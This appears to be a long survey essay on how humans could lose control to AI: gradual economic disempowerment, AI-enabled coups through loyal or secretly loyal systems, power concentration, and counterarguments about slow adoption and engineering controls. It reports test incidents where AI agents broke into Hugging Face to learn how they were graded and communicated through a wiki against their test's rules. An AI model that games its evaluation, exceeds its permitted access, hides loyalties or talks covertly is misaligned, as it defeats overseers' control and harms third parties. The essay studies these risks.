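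Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. They treat beliefs, customs and art as things that spread from person to person and compete for followers. Harmful ones have always existed, but an ideology that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another. The paper gives a small example in Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's system. Sydney did little harm, and the case is evidence that a pattern can pass between AI systems through public text, but not that such patterns will crowd out human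 culture.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but control less and less of what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and materials. Duvenaud imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land, which the rest of society comes to see as criminally decadent because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings. Absolute disempowerment is harder to establish than relative disempowerment because it requires both a shortage of some basic resource and the failure of whatever laws protect the family's acre.

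### How one loss leads to another

Using one institution to repair another can still leave people with less power. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes automated firms to pay everyone an income. Households are safe for the moment, but they now depend on the state for money and have lost the influence they had when the state depended on their taxes. Duvenaud adds that people living on such payments would have a strong reason to campaign full-time for a larger share, and that governments would have a reason to shut them out of politics.

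Controls on AI-made media have a similar drawback, because a state powerful enough to protect people from manipulation can also decide what they see. Giving voters more direct influence over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever was manipulating them. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so shift laws and public attitudes in favour of more automation.

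This is a good reason not to rely on a single safeguard, but it does not show that repairs always fail. Public pensions also make people depend on the state, yet pensioners have kept their political influence. Such dependence becomes much more dangerous if the state no longer needs anyone as a worker, soldier or official.

### What firms and states gain from people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument in terms of return on investment. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do less for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power. States build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies have offered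 free meals and laundry because they needed programmers. If AI produced the income instead, these investments would stop paying off. Even if parents still wanted human teachers, that would not give anyone a reason to fund the school.

Drago and Laine also describe how automation might move up a company's ranks. In their imagined 2030, an AI system does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. At first, most firms stop hiring juniors but don't lay anyone off. Later, a recession or a bad quarter gives them a reason to lay people off. As the systems improve, firms replace managers too, until only the top executives remain. A few boards then conclude that the company would run better without those executives as well. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative. They also list things that could slow the process, including regulation,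 unions, sceptical executives and weak competition.

They expect the owners of the automated firms to hold power at least for a while, so their argument is partly a version of the concentration account. They also deny that the incentives determine the outcome. Norway grew rich on oil but shared the money widely, which they attribute to the strong democracy it already had.

### A firm that keeps its approvals

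An example with invented numbers shows how competition could remove human approval even if nobody wants that result. Two firms handle identical orders and start with half the market each. In the first round, the machine work on an order costs $95. One firm also pays a person $5 to approve each order, while its rival has dropped approval. Both firms sell at cost.

In every later round, the cost of the machine work halves for both firms, but a person's time still costs $5. Each round, the percentage of the approving firm's customers who switch to its rival equals the percentage by which its price exceeds the rival's.

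| Round | Rival's price | Approving firm's price | Price difference | Approving firm's market share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95.00 | $100.00 | 5% | 47% |
| 2 | $47.50 | $52.50 | 11% | 42% |
| 3 | $23.75 | $28.75 | 21% | 33% |
| 4 | $11.88 | $16.88 | 42% | 19% |
| 5 | $5.94 | $10.94 | 84% | 3% |

The approver still costs $5 and works as fast as before. Her $5 was a twentieth of the price in the first round and is almost half of it in the fifth, because machine costs have fallen so far. If they had stayed at $95, the firm would still have 38% of the market after five rounds, and much more time to respond.

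The result also depends on approval being worth nothing to the firm or its customers. Suppose one order in a thousand goes badly wrong without approval, and the firm responsible must pay $6,000. Skipping approval then costs the rival an average of $6 an order and saves it only $5, so the approving firm is cheaper in every round. If the damage falls on outsiders who can't claim compensation, the rival keeps its advantage. Liability law can therefore determine which firm wins. Customers who will pay extra for a human check could also change the outcome, as could a rule that both firms must have one.

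A real firm would probably compromise before it lost nearly all its customers. If its staff reviewed only one order in ten from the start, the cost would fall to 50 cents an order and the firm would keep 42% of the market after five rounds. Like the purchasing manager who samples her agent's orders, it would still have an approval policy, but nine orders in ten would go out without human review.

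### Would owners, advisers or governments stop it?

One objection is that people would still own the machines, so the profits of an automated economy would flow to them and could make them richer than ever. Kulveit and colleagues reply with the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also find it hard to direct something they do not understand. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview of the problem, imagines a board that keeps formal control of its company but sees the share price collapse when it overrules its AI systems, because the systems had the better strategy.

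These replies show that ownership may not bring much influence. They are a weaker reason to expect poverty, because a small share of an enormous economy could still support its owners very well. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even that much. People who own no shares start in a worse position.

Another objection is that people would ask aligned AI advisers how to vote or which products to trust, and these advisers would warn them if humans were starting to lose influence. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope.

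In the two-firm example, however, an honest adviser might make matters worse. If the approving firm's manager asked in the third round how to save the business, the adviser would tell her to drop the approvals. It might add that if every firm did so, nobody would be overseeing the industry's decisions. Both statements would be true, but she could act only on the first, because she can't control what the other firms do. Duvenaud compares this to the approach of a world war, which everyone can see coming and which people may even hasten by trying to prevent it.

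AI advisers could also help people make binding agreements by drafting the terms, checking that everyone keeps them and negotiating for thousands of people at once. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. Duvenaud expects AI to strengthen both competition and the ability to coordinate, and says it is not clear which effect would be stronger.

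He also doubts that everyone would get a loyal adviser. Few people object when a company stops its AI from helping to build bombs, but a government could use similar restrictions to stop it from helping to organise effective protests. Officials might then have systems that do whatever they ask, while citizens have restricted ones. The objection about advisers is therefore strongest for choices that people can make alone, such as avoiding addictive media. It is weaker when success depends on what rivals do, or when people need help against whoever controls the advisers.

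Governments could remove the price difference by requiring approvals at both firms. Kulveit and colleagues support required human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets and taxes on AI revenue, but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces a firm's profit, the more the firm gains by evading it, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. In the fifth round of the example, a foreign firm without approvals could undercut both domestic firms by $5 on an order that costs them $10.94.

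Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this leaves out how societies resist. He argues that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account only reinforces the loss, so society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people also respond to what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widespread belief that AI will leave people powerless could similarly provoke resistance before it happens. The warning has begun to reach a general audience. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented gradual disempowerment as a danger that might be the hardest to stop.

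The criticism is somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss countermeasures and how they could backfire. But they say much less about when countermeasures succeed. Even Critch notes that competition has sometimes pushed industries towards higher safety standards. Resistance may not end well either, and Jedlička himself expects it could bring major social conflict.

The timing of an agreement between countries may matter most. People now have a great deal of influence over their institutions but poor means of coordinating across borders, and Duvenaud expects coordination to improve while human influence declines. An agreement could protect people's place in the economy and government if it comes early, but the parties to a later one might be machines.

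### What a fast intelligence explosion would change

The displacement account does not need an intelligence explosion, and Kulveit and colleagues assume only incremental progress. But one difficulty with a slow version is that people must fail to organise for many years while the evidence accumulates. An explosion would give them less time. If each round in the two-firm example lasts a year, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law can act while the approving firm still has 42% of the market. If each round lasts a month, the approving firm has lost nearly all of its share in five months.

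Critch also wrote a fast version of his story. On day 1, a company releases free software that can negotiate business deals. By day 60, dozens of automated organisations are using it, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day. The public is delighted, and governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the change looks like good news. In the second year, automated factories begin to cover the Earth's surface. Critch takes no position on exactly how fast this could happen. The construction is hard to believe on that schedule, but the political part is more plausible, since it requires only that the benefits arrive faster than governments can work out the harms that will follow.

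A very fast explosion could also happen before most of the economy had changed. Christiano thinks faster progress makes wide deployment less likely, so the same problems would arise inside an AI company instead of across the world. Farms, ports and armies would still need people, and the displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe would hardly have begun. The immediate danger would come from the systems inside that company, or from the few people who command them.

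Duvenaud thinks a sudden jump in capability could help if everyone received a much more capable adviser on the same day and asked it what would be good for humanity. People might then coordinate as they never have before. But he expects better systems to spread gradually, reaching the powerful first. He thinks the most likely course is a mixture of the accounts: people slowly lose their connection to the state, much of the military becomes automated, and then a coup or some new kind of cartel government takes power quickly. A coup today has to win over soldiers and their commanders, who might refuse, but by then a few people with administrator access to the robots might not have to persuade anyone.

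## The concentration account: a few people command the machines

In the concentration account, the machines obey, and control passes to whoever gives the orders. The economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that debate has focused on whether humans can control AI and neglected "who controls those who control the AI". Until now, the people who carry out orders have had some control over those who give them.

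### The power to refuse

A ruler needs soldiers, officials and technicians to arrest opponents in every town and keep the power stations running, and these people can refuse, stall or warn his opponents. An executive who wants to break the law faces a similar risk, because any accountant or engineer he involves may go to the authorities.

In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The group included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so it had formal command of nearly all the country's armed force. But an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

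Rulers therefore have to give people reasons to cooperate. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, Roger Myerson (2024) argues that a large state needs agents who expect its leaders to reward them for putting the state above their local connections. It also needs investors with local roots who trust the state to protect them. Both groups can withhold their cooperation from a leader who treats them badly.

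Needing many people also makes a plot hard to keep secret. Suppose that each person who learns of a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do:

| People the plot needs | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |

Real soldiers and officials watch what their colleagues do, so their choices are not independent. But the example shows how this check could disappear even if each individual were still just as likely to report a plot.

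*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator could build an army and police force of drones and robots that always follow orders, and use them to put down any uprising. Human followers, by contrast, can abandon or overthrow a leader they dislike.

New weapons have previously changed whom rulers need. Carvalho mentions the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with rifles could beat the best swordsmen in the world. Japan's rulers then needed the peasants. A ruler with an automated army might not need any large group of people to fight for him.

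### Three routes to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three routes.

The head of an institution could concentrate power by replacing its staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. He could do this openly and for ordinary reasons, such as saving money. Human officers swear to uphold a constitution, and many armies require them to refuse plainly criminal orders. A system built to obey its commander has no such limit unless someone builds one in. By the time he gives an illegal order, there may be no human left in the chain of command to refuse it.

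A second route is hidden loyalty. The people who build a system could train it to secretly serve them, whoever owns it later. An army might buy robots that pass every security test and then act for the head of the company that made them. Today, many engineers would have to help with such a scheme, or at least fail to notice it. If AI systems did the research, a secretly loyal system could build the same loyalty into its successors.

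The last route is exclusive access to the strongest models. A few people in a company or government might have superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design while everyone else has much weaker systems. An intelligence explosion matters most for this route because it would widen the lead a company has while it uses a new model only internally. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access could threaten institutions by targeting key decision-makers for persuasion.

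These routes have different weaknesses. Replacing an army takes years of purchases and budgets, which legislators can see and block. Exclusive access could come much sooner, but soldiers and officials could still refuse to cooperate with the people who have it. Hidden loyalty avoids both problems, but it requires the builders to deceive every buyer and inspector.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Davidson answered the charge that the idea is science fiction by saying that military coups have been common wherever people could get away with them, and that democracy has been the exception for most of history. This shows that some people will be willing to try, but not that AI will give them the means. Successful coups have been very rare in rich, long-established democracies. But if that is because plotters there could not find enough helpers, it gives little reason to expect that plotters who need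 hardly any would fail.

### Larger organisations with fewer people in charge

Power could also concentrate without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar warned that gradual changes could be as dangerous as a deliberate power grab and could leave a small elite in practical control of the world's political and economic decisions.

Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, explains how this might happen through the job market. He starts from a division between workers that became obvious during the covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because they receive information, apply what they know and send new information to others. "Caretakers" had to go out because their work required them to be present in person. Networkers hold many of the well-paid jobs that guide large organisations. In principle,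 AI could learn any job that people can do over the internet, given enough examples of how experts respond.

Earlier technology replaced human muscle with motors, but it made human brains more useful because electric circuits carried information quickly over long distances. In the twentieth century a much larger share of humanity came to work in the networks that run large organisations, and Myerson suggests that these workers, a literate middle class, may have helped democracy to spread. He fears that AI will send people back to local, physical work. It would also cut the wage bill for administration, so a small number of people could direct much larger corporations and government departments than before.

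Firms may also prefer to invest in their AI rather than in training their staff because an employee who learns a valuable skill can ask for higher pay. People may invest less in their own education too, so Myerson suggests taxing AI to subsidise education.

Myerson worries that concentrated global power could undermine vital political institutions unless societies strengthen the local foundations on which they rest. His earlier paper helps explain his focus on local foundations. Communities and local leaders recognised property rights before any state existed, and he thinks successful states still depend on a working relationship between local and national politics. In a world of caretakers, people would still look after their towns, but few would have a place in the organisations that decide what happens there. Myerson thinks caution is most needed in the leading nations that adopt AI first,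 and he calls all such predictions informed speculation.

Cheaper administration may not lead to larger organisations, because AI could also give a firm of ten people the legal and accounting help that once required whole departments, and so let it compete with much bigger firms. Much depends on who owns the AI. Carvalho expects concentration if the best systems continue to require huge investment and proprietary knowledge. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies absorb much of the energy and logistics industries and become partners of the security services. They could then cut off a whole country's access to AI, a power much like the national strike that the workers they replaced could no longer call. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme that deserves study.

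### Checks between states and branches of government

Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no participant can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A court can restrain a ministry because judges can follow what the ministry did and rule before it is too late. If the ministry had far better AI than the court, the judges would still have their legal authority but might not be able to follow the ministry's actions or rule in time.

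The same reasoning applies between states. A country could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Its rivals would have an incentive to threaten or attack it before that happened. The danger of war could therefore rise before any country had a decisive advantage, even if the leading country never intended to use one.

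To preserve these checks, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI tools that help the branches of government restrain each other, and publish key information about the systems they use, including how those systems are supposed to behave. They also want citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI that can help them detect, document and contest unlawful uses. These safeguards can take years to set up, so they would have to be in place before the explosion began. New powers over AI companies also carry a risk, because a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

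### Does the person giving the orders stay in control?

In the concentration account, the systems remain obedient, unlike in the takeover account, and someone is in charge, unlike in the displacement account. The production web in Critch's story has no ruler, whereas a dictator with a loyal robot army can change course by giving another order.

Outsiders, though, could find it hard to tell which account was coming true. A system with a hidden loyalty passes its tests while pursuing goals its official owner would reject, and a misaligned system might do the same. Inspectors who discovered those goals might not be able to tell whether someone had put them there on purpose.

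Someone who uses AI to seize power needs it to be much more reliable than an ordinary customer does. He has to trust it with the use of force, and he removes the people who could have stopped either him or the machines. If he attempts a coup before developers have stopped AI systems from disobeying and misreporting, he might only make it easier for the machines to take over.

Even perfect obedience would not guarantee effective control. Dictators already suffer from subordinates who tell them what they want to hear. Honest machines would serve them better, but a ruler whose machines wrote every report would have no independent way to check their honesty. Stopping the machines would be harder still. A president can replace a general, but a ruler whom nobody supports would have no one to take over from his robot police if he switched them off, even for a day.

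He could buy systems from rival builders and have them monitor each other, much as past dictators ran competing security services. That would restore some of his control, but he would depend on more people who understood the machines. If he relied on fewer people, he would have to place more trust in the machines that replaced them.

### Would rivals catch up?

Many people expect competition to prevent this concentration because new technology spreads. In a GeekWire column, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni writes that the printing press broke the Church's monopoly on scripture and, four centuries later, helped William Randolph Hearst build a newspaper empire. Etzioni thinks AI will also both spread access and concentrate power, and that it is unclear which will happen faster.

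Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power, and they cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones. But a four-month delay would matter more in an intelligence explosion. They calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if no further bottleneck appeared. Followers who were still four months behind would then lack more than three years of progress at today's pace. If they could copy each advance as easily as they do now, the delay might instead shrink to about twelve days. However, copying is much harder when a company keeps its best model for internal use.

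Carvalho instead replies that only the concentration of markets depends on rivals being unable to catch up. If AI and robots can do the work and the fighting, elites everywhere stop depending on the rest of the population, even if a hundred companies sell equally good systems. Ten countries with equally strong robot armies could keep each other in check while each ruler became safe from his own people. Citizens could get excellent advice from open models, but they still wouldn't have an army. The spread of AI therefore helps against exclusive access but does little to stop rulers from replacing soldiers and officials with machines that obey them.

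*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that powerful capabilities may be harder to monitor and govern when they are widely available, so neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe.

### Would enough people still be able to refuse?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also objects that concentrated power is not yet a catastrophe or a permanent loss of influence. Anyone who predicts either must explain why the available means of correction would fail. The argument from refusal partly explains this, because courts and elections work only if people carry out their decisions, and machines may have replaced those people. But this applies only once machines have replaced many of them, and until then citizens can still object to the replacement.

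Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, rulers will still need officials who can obstruct them. Chan and colleagues add that AI may become superhuman at narrow tasks, such as mathematics or hacking, long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. These are strong objections to the idea that AI will suddenly and completely replace the state, but they are less reassuring about a coup, which needs only enough force to overcome resistance and enough administration to survive the first few months.

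Machines could also refuse some orders. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to set rules against misuse and check their systems for hidden loyalties. Refusal by machines could be a stronger check than human conscience. A plotter who needs a hundred soldiers can look for a hundred willing ones, but he has no alternative if every robot runs the same model and that model refuses. The same uniformity is dangerous if he can change the model, because a single change would make the whole army obey him.

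A robot that refuses unlawful orders has to judge which orders are unlawful. People who fear a machine takeover want machines that accept correction from the humans in charge, while people who fear a coup want machines that sometimes resist those humans. Designers could reconcile these demands by building a system that refuses to carry out a coup but never prevents anyone from shutting it down. A president could still shut it down and replace it with a more obedient one, unless doing so required the consent of people outside his command.

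## Why human control might last, or be given up safely by law

The takeover, displacement and concentration accounts all end with most people unable to correct what machines do. Some writers think people can keep that ability, because society adopts new technology slowly and can limit what machines are allowed to do. Others expect machines to become richer and more influential than people, but think the law could still keep people safe.

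### Slow adoption and unreliable machines

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for lasting human control in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to be similarly transformative, but over decades. They think people can stay in charge without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

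In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) divides the process into four stages. Models improve, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations then rebuild themselves around what the products can do. The last stage is the slowest. When electricity reached factories, owners replaced the central steam engine but kept the belts and gears that carried motion to the machines, and they gained little. They took about forty years to learn to send power wherever a machine needed it, arrange the factory around the production line, and hire and train workers to suit.

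Unreliability also slows adoption. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might always succeed at the same ones, which a firm could safely give it. Or it might fail at random 30% of the time on any task, in which case it would complete a job with ten such tasks as steps less than 3% of the time. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguish between these cases. When the team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had improved by only five to ten percentage points.

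Mistakes in medicine show why cautious organisations wait before relying on automated systems. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases.

Narayanan accepts that a company may soon build an AI system that builds its own successor, but he denies that a humanlike mind, a transformed economy or a superintelligence would automatically follow. The system might only be testing small changes to a training program and keeping the ones that work, which engineers automated long ago. Even a brilliant system would need ten to fifteen years of clinical trials to show that a new drug was safe.

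Slow adoption would give voters and regulators time to act, as the legislature had in the example of the two competing firms when each round lasted a year. But they might not use that time, and Kulveit and colleagues assume only incremental progress in their account of how humans could be displaced. Slow adoption also gives little protection inside an AI company, which can put a new system to work on the day it finishes training.

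Critics doubt that the past is a good guide. A writer on the forum LessWrong, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argues in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* that people moved to brain work when machines took over muscle work, but that it is unclear where they would go when machines take over brain work. The comparison with factories is also imperfect because an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory, whereas an AI system can draft the new layout and write the training manual. Forty years may therefore be a poor estimate for AI, even if organisations remain the slowest part of the process.

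### Limiting power instead of capability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks, from power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A chess program can beat every human player and still have no power outside the game. They accept that capabilities may increase indefinitely, doubt that anyone can rely on alignment, and want to prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. People who fear a takeover usually assume that a very capable system will gain power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals.

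They also think people will remain more capable than the takeover account assumes. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool, so they think the relevant comparison is between AI systems acting alone and people using AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a worldview can seem almost tautological to the people who hold it, so it helps that theirs includes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. They expect that AI will not be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because the world is too random for large improvements. They also expect that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

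The persuasion prediction is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor point to *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study that measured how well language models persuade people. In some of its tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others they were asked to make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. A model could do well on such tests and still be unable to talk anyone into something dangerous.

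If AI overtook people at most tasks, people using AI might not keep up with AI acting alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than follow its advice. They think few important tasks are like chess. Their case for human control depends heavily on this, because people who can only follow an AI's advice are not supervising it.

### Control as ordinary engineering

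Narayanan and Kapoor oppose having a person approve every decision. They expect that person either to approve decisions without checking them, as the purchasing manager did, or to make the firm uncompetitive, as happened to the firm that kept its approvals. They prefer methods that engineers already use. "Least privilege" gives a system only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when something crosses a safety threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Designers can also make actions reversible.

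Suppose the purchasing manager's agent can spend at most $5,000 on an order and $1 million a day, and that suppliers accept cancellations for 24 hours. She still can't read ten thousand orders, but no single order can ruin the company, and if she notices a problem within the day, she can undo most of the damage. The spending limits and cancellation period restore much of the effective control she had lost, at almost no cost per order. They don't help with large, irreversible decisions, such as whether to buy a rival firm, but those are few enough for her to study each one.

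Companies have to choose to use such methods. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where safety and commercial success have gone together. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the industry in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media turned out differently because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than an injury to a car. AI will have uses of both kinds, and Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to gather evidence early about which is which.

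They exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a serious gap. Much of the concentration account is about armies and police forces, and liability law will not deter a general who wants a loyal robot army. Their argument also does not fully answer the fear of patient deception. They say that a system must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, but a misaligned system that plans ahead would pass those tests. They reply that inspectors can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. This may work, but only if the research keeps pace with the systems being built.

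### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) after a series of incidents. During a test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other, although the rules of their test restricted this.

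Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and therefore how quickly it could become good at hacking.

They still think people can keep control. In their view, known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and extra spending on control would achieve more than extra spending on alignment. But they no longer think existing security methods can guarantee control. They want research into controlling more capable agents, usable tools based on that research, and standards that make companies use those tools. They also want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do.

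The incidents strengthen the case for limiting access, but they also give reason to doubt that companies will do so on their own. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid a scandal, yet it left the agents a way to escape. The failure happened before any customer was using the system, so slow adoption offered no protection.

Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is good evidence that warnings can come before a disaster, but weaker evidence that they always will, because people are most likely to discover the agents that hide badly.

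### Services with limited tasks

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a different way to keep AI under control in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He questioned whether very capable AI has to be an agent with its own goals. He described a large collection of services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a book or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Developing new services would be one of these tasks, so the collection could improve quickly and eventually do almost any job without any one system pursuing long-range goals.

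Someone who wanted to build a hospital could get ten designs from one service, have other services estimate the costs and look for faults, and choose a design herself. Omohundro's chess robot resisted being unplugged because it could not win future games if it was switched off. A design service whose task ends after an hour has no such reason to stay switched on. Drexler also thought that differently built systems could check one another's work, since it would be difficult for them to collude.

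His picture fits part of what happened. AI companies use some systems to check others, as Anthropic does with code that Claude writes. But the same general models now do very different jobs, and customers pay for agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Gwern Branwen anticipated this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which argued that agents would outcompete systems that only advise, because waiting for a person wastes time and agents can also choose what to learn from.

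The Hugging Face break-in is a more direct problem for Drexler. The agents had a limited task, a test that would end, and they attacked another company to do well on it. Giving a system a task that ends removes a reason for it to preserve itself, but it may still use harmful means to complete the task. Drexler could reply that these agents had far broader skills and access than their task required. If so, the safety comes from restricting what each service can access, as Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend.

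### Would a machine trust its successor?

A self-improving machine might limit itself. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans starts from Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that seizes all the world's resources to pursue its only goal, making paperclips. Gans models a world in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. He assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in power.

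The paperclip AI then has the same problem with that specialist as people have with the paperclip AI. The specialist wants power rather than paperclips, so it will take the paperclip AI's resources once it is stronger. The paperclip AI foresees that this would leave it with no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It can safely switch on research specialists, since they have no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. They help it get better at making paperclips, but it still has to buy its metal as others do.

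The conclusion is weaker if the successor might be loyal. Suppose the AI can make a million paperclips now, and a loyal power-seeking successor would let it make a hundred million. If it cares only about the expected number, it should build the successor whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1%. In a race it might accept worse odds, because a rival could build such a successor first.

Gans identifies a larger weakness in his own argument. If one AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, it doesn't need a separate successor, and the danger returns. He says his paper can't settle whether this is possible. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 solves the problem by designing Agent-5 to serve Agent-4.

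Little that happened in 2026 supports Gans's argument. People still decide whether to switch on the next model, so an AI system's caution about its successors has had no chance to protect anyone. The agents that shared the wiki treated one another as helpers, but they had similar origins and tasks, so they are a weak test of how an AI would treat a successor with different goals.

### Experiments take time

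A machine trying to overpower people with new weapons or factories would first have to find out what works, and greater intelligence would not make the cells in an experiment grow faster. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that a superintelligence would face the same delays.

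Luuk, a scientist at Pfizer, scores a system's intelligence (*I*), relevant knowledge (*K*) and control over the world (*C*) from 0 to 1, and writes its ability to affect the world as *IKC* + *KC* + *C*. The terms stand for what the system can achieve by discovering things, by following known procedures, and simply by having authority. A system with perfect intelligence, a knowledge score of 0.5 and a control score of 0.1 has a total of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2. Removing all its intelligence reduces the total only to 0.15, while halving its control reduces it to 0.1. The formula illustrates Luuk's view but can't prove it, because he chose it to make control essential. He describes it as an accounting device and not a calibrated law.

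Luuk then simulated agents that test hypotheses one at a time. A superintelligent agent has a 90% chance of picking the best available hypothesis and otherwise picks at random, while an ordinary agent has a 10% chance. Each test takes both agents the same time. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, the superintelligent agent picks a useful one 91% of the time and the ordinary agent 19% of the time, so the superintelligent agent is about five times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches but never exceeds nine times. When Luuk made tests a hundred times slower, to represent physical experiments, even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

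Compulsory approvals had a similar effect. In the simulation of digital work, they cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8, because they add the same wait for fast and slow agents. For example, if a fast agent needs 10 days and a slow one needs 86, adding 30 days to both leaves them at 40 and 116. Deliberate delay therefore takes away much of a fast system's advantage, provided that the system can't get around it.

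The simulation leaves out some of the ways intelligence can save time. A good scientist designs one experiment that settles several questions, and thousands of copies of an AI could run experiments in parallel. Luuk replies that many discoveries have to come in sequence, which does limit the gain from parallel work but doesn't show how large that gain would be.

He also accepts that his argument is much weaker for purely digital work, where a test may take seconds. This is a large exception, because AI research is mostly digital, apart from the time and hardware that training runs need, and so is hacking, the ability that surprised Kapoor and Narayanan in 2026. Luuk's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a new system could invent decisive weapons in a week, but it does not show that an intelligence explosion would be slow. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* also gains control mainly by giving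 good advice, which does not require a laboratory.

### Sharing laws instead of values

Some people expect control to pass to machines but think this need not be a disaster. Amadori and colleagues describe a broad group of experts who expect AI to replace much or nearly all human labour but think people will still take part in the economy, even if only as owners and consumers. People in that position would live off what they own, so their safety would depend on others respecting their property rights.

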